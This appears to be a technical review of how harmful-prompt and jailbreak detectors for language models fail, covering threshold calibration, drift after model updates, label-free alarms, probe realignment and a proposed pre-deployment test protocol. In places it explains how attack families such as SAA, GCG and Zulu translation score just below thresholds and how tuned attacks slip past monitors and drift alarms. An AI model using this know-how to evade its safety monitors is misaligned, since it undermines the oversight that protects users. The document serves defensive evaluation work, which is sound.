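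Progress is also uneven, so an operator can't discard old attacks. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared the cost of jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. The cost for the weakest model was less than a hundredth of that.

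An attack can become outdated within weeks. The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after its public release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak by the time the model returned on July 1.

A more capable model can also make possible attacks that no old test set covers. The UK AI Security Institute gives the example of an attacker who talks to a model in a language or code that the model understands but a weaker monitor doesn't. If an operator upgrades the model but keeps the old monitor, the number of such languages and codes can grow.

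## Why can a detector rank prompts well and still fail at its threshold?

AUROC compares the score of every harmful prompt with that of every harmless one, but a threshold depends almost entirely on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores. If those scores shift, or if an attack's scores cluster just below them, a detector can keep an AUROC above 0.9 and still flag a quarter of harmless prompts or miss nearly all of an attack family. Tehabsim and colleagues found both failures in the same detector.

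### How harmless prompts set the threshold

For a tolerated FPR of α, the threshold is the 1 − α quantile of the calibration scores. The calculation uses no harmful prompts, so the operator chooses the FPR and has to accept the resulting TPR.

The rule works if later harmless prompts resemble the calibration prompts. Suppose an operator draws n calibration prompts and one new prompt from the same traffic. The new prompt is equally likely to hold any rank among the n + 1 scores, so its chance of scoring above the k-th highest calibration score is k/(n + 1). With 200 calibration prompts and the threshold at the tenth highest score, the chance is 10/201, or about 5%. If the new prompt comes from different traffic, this calculation no longer applies, and the prompt may be much more likely than the calibration prompts to score high.

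Even with the right traffic, 5% is only an average over possible calibration sets. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for how many harmless examples an operator needs:

n ≈ 4/(r²α),

where r is the acceptable relative error. To keep a 1% FPR between 0.75% and 1.25%, r is 0.25 and n is 6,400. For an FPR of 0.1% with the same relative error, n is 64,000. With only 200 examples and a target of 5%, the true FPR could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. At a target of 1%, the likely error is larger than the target itself.

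Companies that serve many users need low target refusal rates. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their exchange classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat prompts. On Anthropic's own traffic it refused 0.038%, so one collection of real users' prompts was only a rough guide to another. Users got fewer refusals, but a threshold that refuses less than planned also lets through attacks that the operator could have caught at the refusal rate it had accepted.

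### From written instructions to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested five detectors on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. Four of them use the model's internals:

- MTK, which follows a prompt's nearest stored examples through the layers.
- GradSafe, which compares the weight changes a prompt would cause in training with those of known unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect, which compares activations with a direction typical of refusals.
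- A linear probe trained on MTK's stored examples.

The fifth, windowed perplexity, reads only the text and measures how surprising each stretch of it is to a language model.

For each detector, the researchers first set a threshold for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions written by employees of the software company Databricks. They then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real users. The detectors flagged these shares of them:

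| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With 200 calibration prompts, chance alone would rarely push the FPR above about 9%, but 16 of the 20 results are higher. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave a lower FPR, so the size of the calibration set doesn't explain the gap. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations had an FPR above 5%, and removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak hardly changed this.

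The cause is that Dolly prompts get lower scores than real users' prompts, which puts the threshold too low. MTK and the linear probe have an extra reason to score them low, because 300 of their 800 harmless examples also come from Dolly. The researchers kept those exact prompts out of the calibration set, but new Dolly prompts still resemble the stored ones. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not perfectly. (The thresholds that Tsatsos moved from XSTest to OR-Bench failed in the opposite direction, missing most of the toxic prompts.)

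Recalibrating on ToxicChat brought the FPR close to 5% but also lowered the TPR, because much of the detection had depended on the low threshold. Averaged over twelve attack families, MTK's TPR on Llama-2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, and the linear probe's TPR on Vicuna fell from 76.5% to 40.3%. Tehabsim and colleagues roughly reproduced one of the high TPRs that Zhang and colleagues reported for MTK at a threshold set on Dolly, catching 92.9% of the prompts from one attack on Llama-2 compared with the original 95%. But an operator can't get that TPR at a 5% FPR on traffic like ToxicChat.

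### Attacks that score just below the threshold

The average of 57% hides large differences between attack families. The clearest example is SAA, which puts a harmful request into a template and adds a string of odd characters. After recalibration for a 5% FPR, MTK had these results:

| Model | FPR on ToxicChat | AUROC for SAA | SAA prompts caught | Average caught, twelve families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
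| Llama-2 | 5.4% | 0.942 | 11.4% | 57.0% |
| Llama-3 | 3.2% | 0.918 | 0.2% | 74.2% |
| Mistral | 4.8% | 0.981 | 100% | 60.8% |
| Vicuna | 4.2% | 0.850 | 2.6% | 55.4% |

An AUROC of 0.94 means that an average SAA prompt scores above 94% of harmless prompts. If every SAA prompt scored above exactly 94% of them, a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts would miss the whole family, and one that flags 7% would catch all of it. Llama-2 is close to this case. Lowering its threshold enough to raise the FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% increases the share of SAA prompts caught from 11.4% to 100%. Only 11 of the 500 harmless prompts lie between those two thresholds, so a slightly different calibration set could have produced a threshold that catches every SAA prompt instead of missing most of them.

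If the scores had followed two bell curves of equal width with the same AUROC, MTK would have caught about 73% of the SAA prompts on Llama-2 at that FPR. The low figure comes mostly from where the scores are concentrated, which AUROC doesn't measure. Other families show the same pattern. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.902 for requests translated into Zulu but caught only 3.4% of them. On Mistral, it caught every SAA prompt, but its AUROC for AutoDAN prompts was 0.925 and it caught only 10.8% of them.

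Nearly all the released prompts for the SAA attack repeat one request, but the replacement set of 850 requests gave almost the same results. When the researchers removed the odd characters from that set, MTK caught 93.5% of the prompts on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3. The characters contain no harmful request, but they evidently moved the prompts below the threshold on these two models.

Some misses come from poor ranking rather than a badly placed threshold. The linear probe on Llama-3 had an AUROC of 0.586 for SAA, and HiddenDetect had 0.090, so no threshold would have made either useful against these attacks. Windowed perplexity caught every SAA prompt on three of the models because random-looking characters have high perplexity, but it missed most attacks written in fluent language. An operator could therefore use it alongside an internal detector.

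A stricter budget makes the gaps wider. The table gives each detector's lowest and highest average TPR across the four models:

| Detector | 5% budget | 1% budget |
|---|---|---|
| MTK | 55.4–74.2% | 12.5–36.9% |
| Linear probe | 40.3–70.5% | 18.8–41.6% |
| GradSafe | 35.0–69.7% | 17.8–22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 8.5–52.9% | 0.8–26.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 12.1–25.2% | 8.5–17.1% |

The researchers had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect to some of the models, so the table does not rank all five detectors fairly. MTK and the linear probe are easier to compare, but a buyer could choose badly between them by relying on AUROC. On Llama-3, MTK had the higher average AUROC (0.962 against 0.938), but at a 1% budget it caught 17.4% of attacks, while the probe caught 41.6%.

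In Zhang and colleagues' own results, MTK's detection rate for GCG prompts also fell, from 93% at an FPR of 5% to 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that several detectors of hidden instructions separated the classes reasonably well overall but did poorly at very low FPRs. It suggests that this is due more to the arrangement of the scores than to their ranking, though it didn't include a dedicated test. Duan's probes also lost far more TPR at a 1% FPR after fine-tuning than their small falls in AUC would suggest.

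The exact figures from Tehabsim and colleagues apply to four models from 2023 and 2024 and to attackers who copy published prompts without adapting them to the detector. Attackers who did adapt them would probably lower the TPRs further. Some of the missed prompts may be harmless in practice, though, because the researchers count attack prompts whether or not they work. When they checked 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. Neither point affects the false alarms, which came from harmless users' prompts.

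### How MTK's stored examples change its results

MTK's scores also depend on which examples it stores. The bank holds 800 harmless prompts and 800 malicious ones, and 600 of the malicious ones come from a single collection, PKU-SafeRLHF. At each layer, MTK averages the places of the k nearest harmless examples in the ranked bank, which gives

r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) × Σ mⱼ,

where mⱼ is the number of malicious examples closer than the j-th nearest harmless one, and the sum runs from j = 1 to k. With the usual k of 10, r is at least 5.5, and every malicious example that comes ahead of any of the ten raises it.

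An isolation forest then combines the values from all the layers into one score. It fits many random decision trees to the values of harmless prompts and gives a high score to any prompt the trees can separate from the rest in a few steps. MTK therefore measures how unusual a prompt's values are, which is not quite the same as how close the prompt is to malicious examples. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts had fewer malicious examples ahead of their nearest harmless neighbours than ordinary harmless prompts did, but on Mistral they had more.

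To find out whether the bank caused the misses, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 600 PKU-SafeRLHF examples with prompts built like SAA attacks, none of them from the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with other PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. They refitted the forest and recalibrated the threshold each time, and averaged the results over three banks. The TPRs were:

| Model | SAA: original bank | SAA: control | SAA: attack-like examples | Other eleven families: original bank | Others: control | Others: attack-like examples |
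|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

The formula explains the gains. The new malicious examples lie close to SAA prompts, so they rank ahead of the harmless neighbours and raise r. The drop in TPR for the other families is harder to explain. Perhaps some harmless prompts also lie near the new examples, which would raise those prompts' scores and therefore the threshold. On Llama-2, the control swap lowered the other families' TPR just as much, so the attack-like examples probably weren't responsible there. On Mistral, the attack-like examples sharply lowered the other families' TPR and didn't help against SAA.

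One of MTK's main attractions is that it needs no jailbreak examples, and an operator who repairs it this way also loses that advantage. The operator has to know about an attack before adding prompts like it, and then has to recheck every other family.

Even the choice of ordinary examples can matter. Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test prompts and the forest fixed and redrew only the bank at random. On Mistral, the share of SAA prompts caught ranged from 0% to 100%. The released software uses one random seed per model, and the seed for Mistral gave the 100% in the earlier table. Over 50 seeds, the median was 30.3%. The released seeds had the highest average AUROC of all 50 on three of the models and the second highest on Llama-2, so the results that most readers know are close to the best case. (Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about how the seeds came to be chosen.)

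Zhang and colleagues varied the bank's size and sources and concluded that MTK still worked well. They measured this by AUROC, which changes much less from bank to bank than the TPR for a single family. But the bank's entries can affect AUROC too. The released Llama-2 bank included three badly formatted entries from PKU-SafeRLHF, which often ranked close to SAA prompts. Across 50 banks, those with more such entries tended to have a higher AUROC for SAA, and replacing the entries with ordinary ones lowered it. Part of MTK's apparent ability to rank SAA prompts on Llama-2 therefore came from formatting errors in the bank.

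### When an update moves the scores

A new model can have the same effect as new users. Shire and Kim's probes kept their AUROC through public model updates. But when Shire and Kim reused each probe's old threshold, which they had set for a 1% FPR, the FPR at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

The FPR rose most when Mistral-7B changed from its base version to its chat version, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058. The probe also caught 79.1% of harmful prompts, up from 39.6%, so only its errors on harmless prompts increased. Between two versions of the Mistral chat model, the probe instead missed more harmful prompts. Its TPR fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, although the AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

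Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve. A threshold for a 1% FPR then lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. The AUROC doesn't change, because the scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount. With a 5% target, the same shift would raise the FPR to about 37%, which is roughly seven times the target instead of fifteen, so the relative error is larger when the target is stricter.

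Real updates also change how widely the scores spread. Shire and Kim calculated the change in FPR from the new mean and standard deviation, and the result was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in 57 of 63 cases. When they used only the shift in the mean, it was that close in only 46.

Safety training changed the threshold's false positive rate (FPR) more than ordinary training did. After 25 steps of fine-tuning Mistral-7B, the FPR at the worst layer was 21 times its target when the training data was a safety dataset, compared with 1.6 times when it was general instructions. Shire and Kim think safety training may push harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side, but they ran each kind of training only once.

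Updates from one chat model to another may be less risky for users. Nine of the ten large increases in FPR came from updates to base models, and the tenth update also added a system message to every prompt. But the fall in TPR to 36.5% happened between two chat models, with no change in the prompt format.

### Counting the alarms

Because most prompts are harmless, even a small FPR produces many false alarms. Suppose 100,000 harmless and 100 harmful prompts reach Llama-2, with MTK as the detector. Tehabsim and colleagues' figures give:

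| Threshold | FPR | TPR | False alarms | Harmful prompts caught | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% budget, set on Dolly | 23.6% | 96.5% | 23,600 | about 97 | 0.4% |
| 5% budget, set on ToxicChat | 5.4% | 57.0% | 5,400 | 57 | 1.0% |
| 1% budget, set on ToxicChat | 1.4% | 12.5% | 1,400 | about 13 | 0.9% |

Recalibration removes 18,200 false alarms but misses about 40 more harmful prompts. Going from a 5% to a 1% budget removes another 4,000 false alarms, but it doesn't make an alarm more likely to be correct, because the TPR falls proportionally more than the FPR. The linear probe does better at that budget, with about 1,200 false alarms and 36 harmful prompts caught, so 2.9% of its alarms are correct. These low FPRs are rough estimates, since 1.4% of 500 test prompts is only seven prompts.

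The TPRs also weight every attack family equally, but real attackers won't use them all equally often. If all 100 harmful prompts used SAA, the recalibrated detector would catch about 11 of them at the 5% budget.

A looser budget may mostly catch attacks that would have failed anyway. When Luo and colleagues doubled the budget of their attention-based detector from 5% to 10%, it blocked 28 more of the jailbreaks that didn't work on Llama, but only four more of those that did.

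How many false alarms an operator can accept depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system refuses every flagged prompt, 5,400 refusals per 100,000 harmless prompts would drive users away. Anthropic instead uses a probe as a first stage, which sends flagged exchanges to a language-model classifier for a closer check. In a month-long trial on real traffic, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system refused only 0.05%. A second stage can clear most false alarms, but it never receives the harmful prompts that the first stage misses. With the recalibrated MTK as the first stage, 43 of the 100 harmful prompts would be missed.

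## Can a failing detector be noticed and repaired without new labels?

Without new labels, an operator can notice some failures and can often repair an activation probe after the model is fine-tuned. The most dangerous failure, when harmful prompts start to score like harmless ones, is also the hardest to notice.

A failing detector can stay confident while its accuracy falls sharply, as in Sahoo and colleagues' simulation. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) notes that labels rarely arrive in real time, so a periodic check may find the fault only days or weeks later. To find it sooner, an operator has to look for it in the detector's scores.

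### Alarms on the distribution of scores

Leong tested an alarm that stores the first 100 scores in a stream of prompts as a reference and compares them with the latest 100. For any score s, let F_ref(s) and F_now(s) be the shares of the two sets at or below s. The alarm computes the largest gap between them, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = max over s of |F_now(s) − F_ref(s)|.

If 95 of the reference scores are at or below 0.2 but only 60 of the latest ones are, D is at least 0.35. To set the alarm's threshold, Leong recorded the largest D in each of 50 harmless streams and took the 97th percentile.

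The main test used four text guards: two small fine-tuned classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and the larger Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests, real jailbreaks or GCG attacks. In 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), the alarm went off after the switch and stayed silent on a matching stream with no switch. The average delay was about 40 prompts. Depending on the guard, 2.0% to 9.5% of the harmless streams set off a false alarm. No guard had the shortest delay for every source. Paraphrased requests took 28 prompts to set off the alarm on DeBERTa and 86 on ShieldGemma, while GCG attacks took 37 on DeBERTa and 28 on ShieldGemma.

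We can learn little about failing detectors from these results, because most prompts after the switch were harmful. Even a perfect detector's scores would have jumped and set off the alarm. Leong says that the test measures a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The switch was also unusually abrupt. In a simulation where only some of the prompts changed, the alarm went off in at least 80% of streams only when the share of changed prompts reached 20%. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, needed a share of only 4% but took about 930 prompts.

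Harmless changes in traffic can also set off the alarm. When Leong mixed ordinary questions with code, creative writing and longer conversations, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm's threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the detector has become worse.

The alarm did worst on attacks that had fooled the detector. Leong took 22 prompts whose GCG suffixes had made DeBERTa score harmful requests as safe, and the alarm on DeBERTa's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Most of these prompts scored about 0.01, as harmless ones do, so the distribution of scores hardly changed. In a smaller test with real jailbreaks not tuned against the guards, the alarm worked in 17 of 20 runs.

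Rare attacks are hard to notice even if nobody has tuned them. If a share π of prompts is harmful, changes in their scores can shift F_now by at most π. With one harmful prompt in a thousand, a detector could go from catching every attack to missing them all, and D would change by at most 0.001, far below the 0.292 that Leong used as one alarm threshold.

Shifts in the scores of harmless prompts, like those Shire and Kim found after model updates, are much easier to notice. If the scores are normally distributed, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations increases the FPR from 1% to about 15% and gives a D of about 0.48, well above that threshold.

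An operator can catch some of the attacks a detector misses by comparing its scores with a second detector's. DeBERTa scored 49 of Leong's attacked prompts as safe. An alarm for unusually large disagreement with Llama Guard caught 37 of them, and one for disagreement with Text-Moderation caught 46. This works less well if the attacker has access to both detectors. In a test with two versions of a larger DeBERTa, an attack tuned against both got 6 of 13 harmful prompts past them. After a model update, a text guard that reads only prompts could serve as the second detector for an activation probe, because the update doesn't change the guard's scores.

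Operators can find some silent failures just by checking the logs. Leong asked three reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to score 100 prompts with a limit of 16 output tokens. None gave a valid score for any prompt, because hidden reasoning used up the limit. Software that replaces an empty answer with a default score hides this failure, but an operator can find it by counting empty answers.

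### A recalibration that did nothing

Leong also tried to correct the guards after an alarm, using conformal prediction. In this method, a detector returns a set of possible labels, using calibration prompts to make the set large enough to include the correct label 90% of the time. The detector abstains if the set contains both labels or neither. The 90% rate holds only if new prompts resemble the calibration prompts. On paraphrased harmful requests, Llama Guard's sets included the correct label 17.5% of the time, down from 89%.

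The usual correction gives more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new traffic. To estimate this resemblance, Leong trained a classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones using the guard's internal vectors. For three of the four guards, whose vectors have between 768 and 4,096 entries, the classifier separated the two groups perfectly. Every calibration prompt then received the same minimum weight, so the reweighting had almost no effect. Llama Guard's figure for paraphrased requests rose by only 1.5 points.

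Compressing the vectors to 32 numbers raised the share of Llama Guard's sets containing the correct label from 55.5% to 88.5% on real jailbreaks. But Leong didn't measure how often the guard abstained, and a detector that puts both labels in every set would reach 100%.

### Detectors that abstain

Malware researchers had already built detectors that withhold doubtful decisions. Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, wanted to identify an ageing detector before its performance dropped. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, made the method faster and tested it on more realistic data. For a linear detector such as DREBIN, their version, Transcendent, works as follows:

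1. Set aside some labelled apps from the training period as a calibration set.
2. Measure how badly each app fits its class. For DREBIN, apps close to the boundary between the classes fit worst.
3. Let the detector classify a new app as usual. The app's credibility is the share of calibration apps in the predicted class that fit it equally badly or worse.
4. If the credibility is below the threshold for that class, withhold the decision and send the app to an analyst.

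Suppose the detector classifies an app as malicious, and only 6 of 200 malicious calibration apps are at least as close to the boundary. The app's credibility is 6/200, or 0.03, which is below a threshold of 0.10, so it goes to the analyst. Barbero and colleagues chose the thresholds using old labelled apps, so the method needs no new labels to make these decisions.

DREBIN, a malware detector, was trained on Android apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years. With the most accurate version of the rejection method, the AUT for F1, which summarizes F1 over the test period, rose from 0.48 on all apps to 0.95 on those the detector didn't reject. Using DREBIN's own probabilities to decide what to reject raised it only from 0.46 to 0.53. Rejections averaged about 26 apps a day, against a planned 20. The rate rose each year, which is a warning sign that can be seen without labels.

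In two versions of the method, the F1 on rejected apps was zero, which shows only that the detector would have missed all the rejected malware. Barbero and colleagues take it to mean that every rejected app would have been misclassified, but F1 doesn't count harmless apps that a detector correctly passes. Only about 14 malicious apps a day arrived in this collection, so nearly half of the rejected apps, if not more, must have been harmless.

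The first test of Transcend was easier because it simulated drift by combining two datasets, and by one measure its training and test malware differed almost four times as much as in the later study. Barbero and colleagues also note that the method can miss a new malware family whose features look just like those of harmless apps. Such apps can fit the harmless class well, so the detector passes them with high credibility. A jailbreak whose activations resemble those of ordinary prompts would be hard to catch for the same reason.

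### Does confidence stay reliable?

Abstaining helps only if a detector is less confident when it is wrong. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) tested this on newer Android apps in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*. They compared 16 combinations of detector and confidence score, retraining each detector every month on 400 newly labelled apps, and reported results for July 2022 to December 2024.

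A random choice of 400 apps would have contained about 12% of a month's errors. The 400 least certain apps contained between 17% and 31%, depending on the uncertainty score, so every score was better than chance, but most errors were among the other apps. Some detectors were wrong unusually often when they were most confident. With one score from a detector called CADE, 16.8% of the most confident 1% of decisions were wrong, compared with about 8% of all decisions for a typical detector.

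Herzog and colleagues then had the detectors withhold about 400 decisions a month. F1 on the remaining apps fell for nine of the 16 combinations. It rose by 6 to 7 points for all four that used Transcendent's credibility, though the best of them reached only 45.4%. Herzog and colleagues set the thresholds using only past scores, without labels, whereas Barbero and colleagues had used labelled calibration data. The two studies also tested different apps, so their results aren't directly comparable.

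The choice of score used to decide when to abstain can matter more than the detector. HCC had an F1 of 39.1% without abstaining. When it abstained on some apps, its F1 on the rest fell to 25.8% with one score and rose to 43.2% with another, although the underlying classifications were identical. F1 can fall because the detector withholds correct but borderline detections, which an analyst may then confirm, so a lower F1 doesn't necessarily mean that more malware gets through.

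In 13 of the 16 combinations, confidence also became worse over time at ranking errors as less certain than correct decisions. HCC's second score, the one that had improved F1, ended slightly below chance at this ranking. On another dataset, a detector's F1 rose while its confidence ranking fell below chance, so good accuracy doesn't show that a detector will abstain on the right cases.

### Predicting which probes will fail

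Duan tried to identify the probes at greatest risk of failing before testing them on an updated model. The predictor estimates how much a probe's AUC will change, using the type of update, the task, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and measurements of how the old model's activations separate the classes.

For comparison, Duan built lookup tables of average changes, for example by layer and type of update. Each test left out one group of results and checked how well the predictions ranked the results in that group. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order matches the actual order perfectly, and 0 means there is no relationship between them.

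| Group left out | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One detection task | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |

Duan had set a gain of 0.05 as the threshold for success. The predictor reached it in three tests but not in the test on an unseen model, which is the closest to adopting an unfamiliar model. The benchmark has only two models, so in that test the predictor learned from one and was applied to the other. The gain for an unseen task is also uncertain, because Duan picked the best of several predictors in each test and compared it with the best of eight tables.

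The type of update, the task, the layer and similar simple facts gave a correlation of 0.669 on their own, and adding everything else raised it only to 0.703. Still, checking the 30% of probes ranked riskiest first found up to 38 percentage points more of the large AUC drops than the alternatives did. An operator with hundreds of probes could use such a ranking to decide which to test first, but Duan warns against using it as a substitute for testing.

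### Mapping the new activations back

If fine-tuning has moved the signal without erasing it, an operator may be able to move it back. Duan's label-free realignment uses the old model to work out how the activations have changed:

1. Collect a set of prompts, which don't need labels.
2. Run each prompt x through the old model M and the updated model M′, and record the activations φ(M, x) and φ(M′, x) at the same layer.
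3. Fit a matrix A so that Aφ(M′, x) is as close as possible to φ(M, x) over all the prompts.
4. For each new prompt, apply A to the updated model's activations and give the result to the old probe.

If an update only swaps the first two entries of every activation vector, the matrix learns to swap them back, and the probe again receives the numbers it was trained on. As with Sadeghi and Becker's maps between model families, the operator can build the map into the probe by storing Aᵀw as its new weights, then delete the old model. The repaired probe takes no more compute to run than the original.

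Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, task, layer and other settings, covering three updates. In 111 of them, the probe had lost enough accuracy to need repair, and realignment repaired all 111, including 51 for privacy and 27 for harmful prompts. A repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but the reported results far exceeded it. Privacy probes returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and harmful-prompt probes returned to 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes worse, so the gain came from matching each prompt's old and new activations.

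A restored AUC doesn't show that the old threshold works, so the operator still needs harmless prompts to recalibrate it. Realignment also can't improve on the original probe. If a new jailbreak would have fooled the probe on the old model, mapping the activations back will probably let it through again. (Retraining a detector on its own labels can adapt it to gradual changes in attacks, but it can also reinforce mistakes.)

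### Why the method may not work on an unrelated model

Realignment needs activations from the old model for the same prompts. An operator who has lost access to that model can't produce them, so it makes sense to save some before retiring the model. The method also assumes that the two models have the same architecture and tokenizer, so that layer 12 in one corresponds to layer 12 in the other. Duan tested it only on updates to Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, not between model families.

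Layers in unrelated models don't match so neatly. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) learned maps between seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, covering 42 pairs. The maps worked best when they estimated each layer of one model from several layers of the other and varied the mixture by prompt. Using only the best-matching layer made them clearly worse. The researchers also moved probes that detect wrong answers to trivia questions from one model to another. The moved probes had an average AUC of only 0.66 to 0.69, but this is a harder test than detecting harmful prompts, since models don't all get the same questions wrong.

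*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to hope that a linear map can work between different models. It proves that if two models give identical output scores for every input, then under standard conditions their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear map and a constant shift. Real models don't give identical outputs, and many probes read earlier layers, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a probe moved between models will work.

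Lee and Kondor also tested a method related to Duan's across families. They trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B, fitted a map using unlabelled text, and kept only the directions that at least one of their 11 probes used. The AUROCs were:

| Probe | Original Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | Qwen-Coder-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.926 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.974 | 0.926 | 0.838 | 0.669 |
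| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.781 | 0.793 | 0.773 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.820 |

Three of the four probes lost at most 0.07 on Mistral, but the jailbreak probe lost about 0.30. It also lost 0.14 on Qwen-Coder, which is the same size and from the same family as the source model. Sadeghi and Becker had moved truthfulness and sentiment probes between model families with moderate losses, but those results wouldn't have predicted such a large drop for jailbreaks. An operator could move all four probes with the same unlabelled text, but would need labelled jailbreaks to discover that the jailbreak probe had largely stopped working.

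## What tests before deployment would reveal the failure?

A test can reveal the failure before deployment if it uses a model and attacks newer than any the detector's developers worked with. It also has to measure what fraction of each attack family the detector catches at a false-positive rate (FPR) that users would tolerate. Most of the steps come from published work. The table lists them all in order and marks the proposed ones as "new". Nobody has yet run all of them on one detector.

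| Step | Origin |
|---|---|
| 1. Record exact versions and set the pass mark in advance | Evertz and colleagues for versions, Duan for the pass mark |
| 2. Develop on older models and attacks, test on newer ones | Pendlebury and colleagues for apps; new for models |
| 3. Match harmless and harmful prompts in period, source and format | Pendlebury and colleagues for period, Waibl and colleagues for format |
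| 4. Count alarms with harmful prompts as rare as in use | Pendlebury and colleagues |
| 5. Hold out the newest version, a model family, a larger size and a fine-tune | New as a set |
| 6. Run the detector frozen, recalibrated and retrained | New as a set |
| 7. Compare it with a text-only classifier | Tsatsos; its use as a control is new |
| 8. Report the true-positive rate (TPR) per attack family, with several reference sets | Tehabsim and colleagues |
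| 9. Repeat the test over successive releases | Chow and colleagues for apps; new for models |
| 10. Let people attack the whole system, then run it silently on live traffic | Cunningham and colleagues |

### Versions, dates and proportions

A test result applies only to the exact detector and model tested. Evertz and colleagues advise researchers to record the endpoint version, the commit ID (which identifies one version of a set of files) or the date of access, because even a small change to a tokenizer or system prompt can alter a model's behaviour. For open models, they also advise recording the level of quantization.

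The detector needs its own version number. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote a classifier's rules and retrained it without releasing a new model. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology "fallbacks", in which a less capable model answers a flagged request, by about 85%. Any false positive rate measured at Fable 5's launch was then out of date, although the model's name hadn't changed.

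The malware field's first constraint, that training data must predate test data, has to cover both models and attacks. Let m and a stand for any model and any attack that the developers used, and m′ and a′ for any in the test. Then

time(m) < time(m′) and time(a) < time(a′).

If an engineer tries a probe on a model and then switches to a better layer based on the result, that model has been used for development, even if the probe was never trained on it. Pendlebury and colleagues split their training data by date as well, so they can tune a detector on the later part without using the test set. With five releases of a model, an engineer could fit the detector on the first three, choose the layer and other settings on the fourth, and test on the fifth.

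A tester should date each attack by when somebody first used or published the method. Running GCG against this month's model produces new prompts, but the attack family is still from 2023. Chow and colleagues calculate what share of the malware in a test set belongs to families already present in the training data, and a tester could do the same for attack families. If that share is 100%, the test covers only known methods.

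A text guard's development also includes the training of its underlying language model, and test attacks can leak into that training data. In one experiment, Evertz and colleagues found that leaking 20% of the test data into fine-tuning raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives June 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff. The training data of a guard built on such a model could include any jailbreak published before then, so a fair test would need jailbreaks published later.

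The second constraint, that both classes come from the same period, should extend to source and format. The best data would be harmless and harmful prompts from the same month of the same service's logs. If the logs contain too few attacks, the tester can put harmless requests into the same jailbreak templates as the harmful ones, as Waibl and colleagues did. Both classes also need the same mix of lengths and languages, and the same system message.

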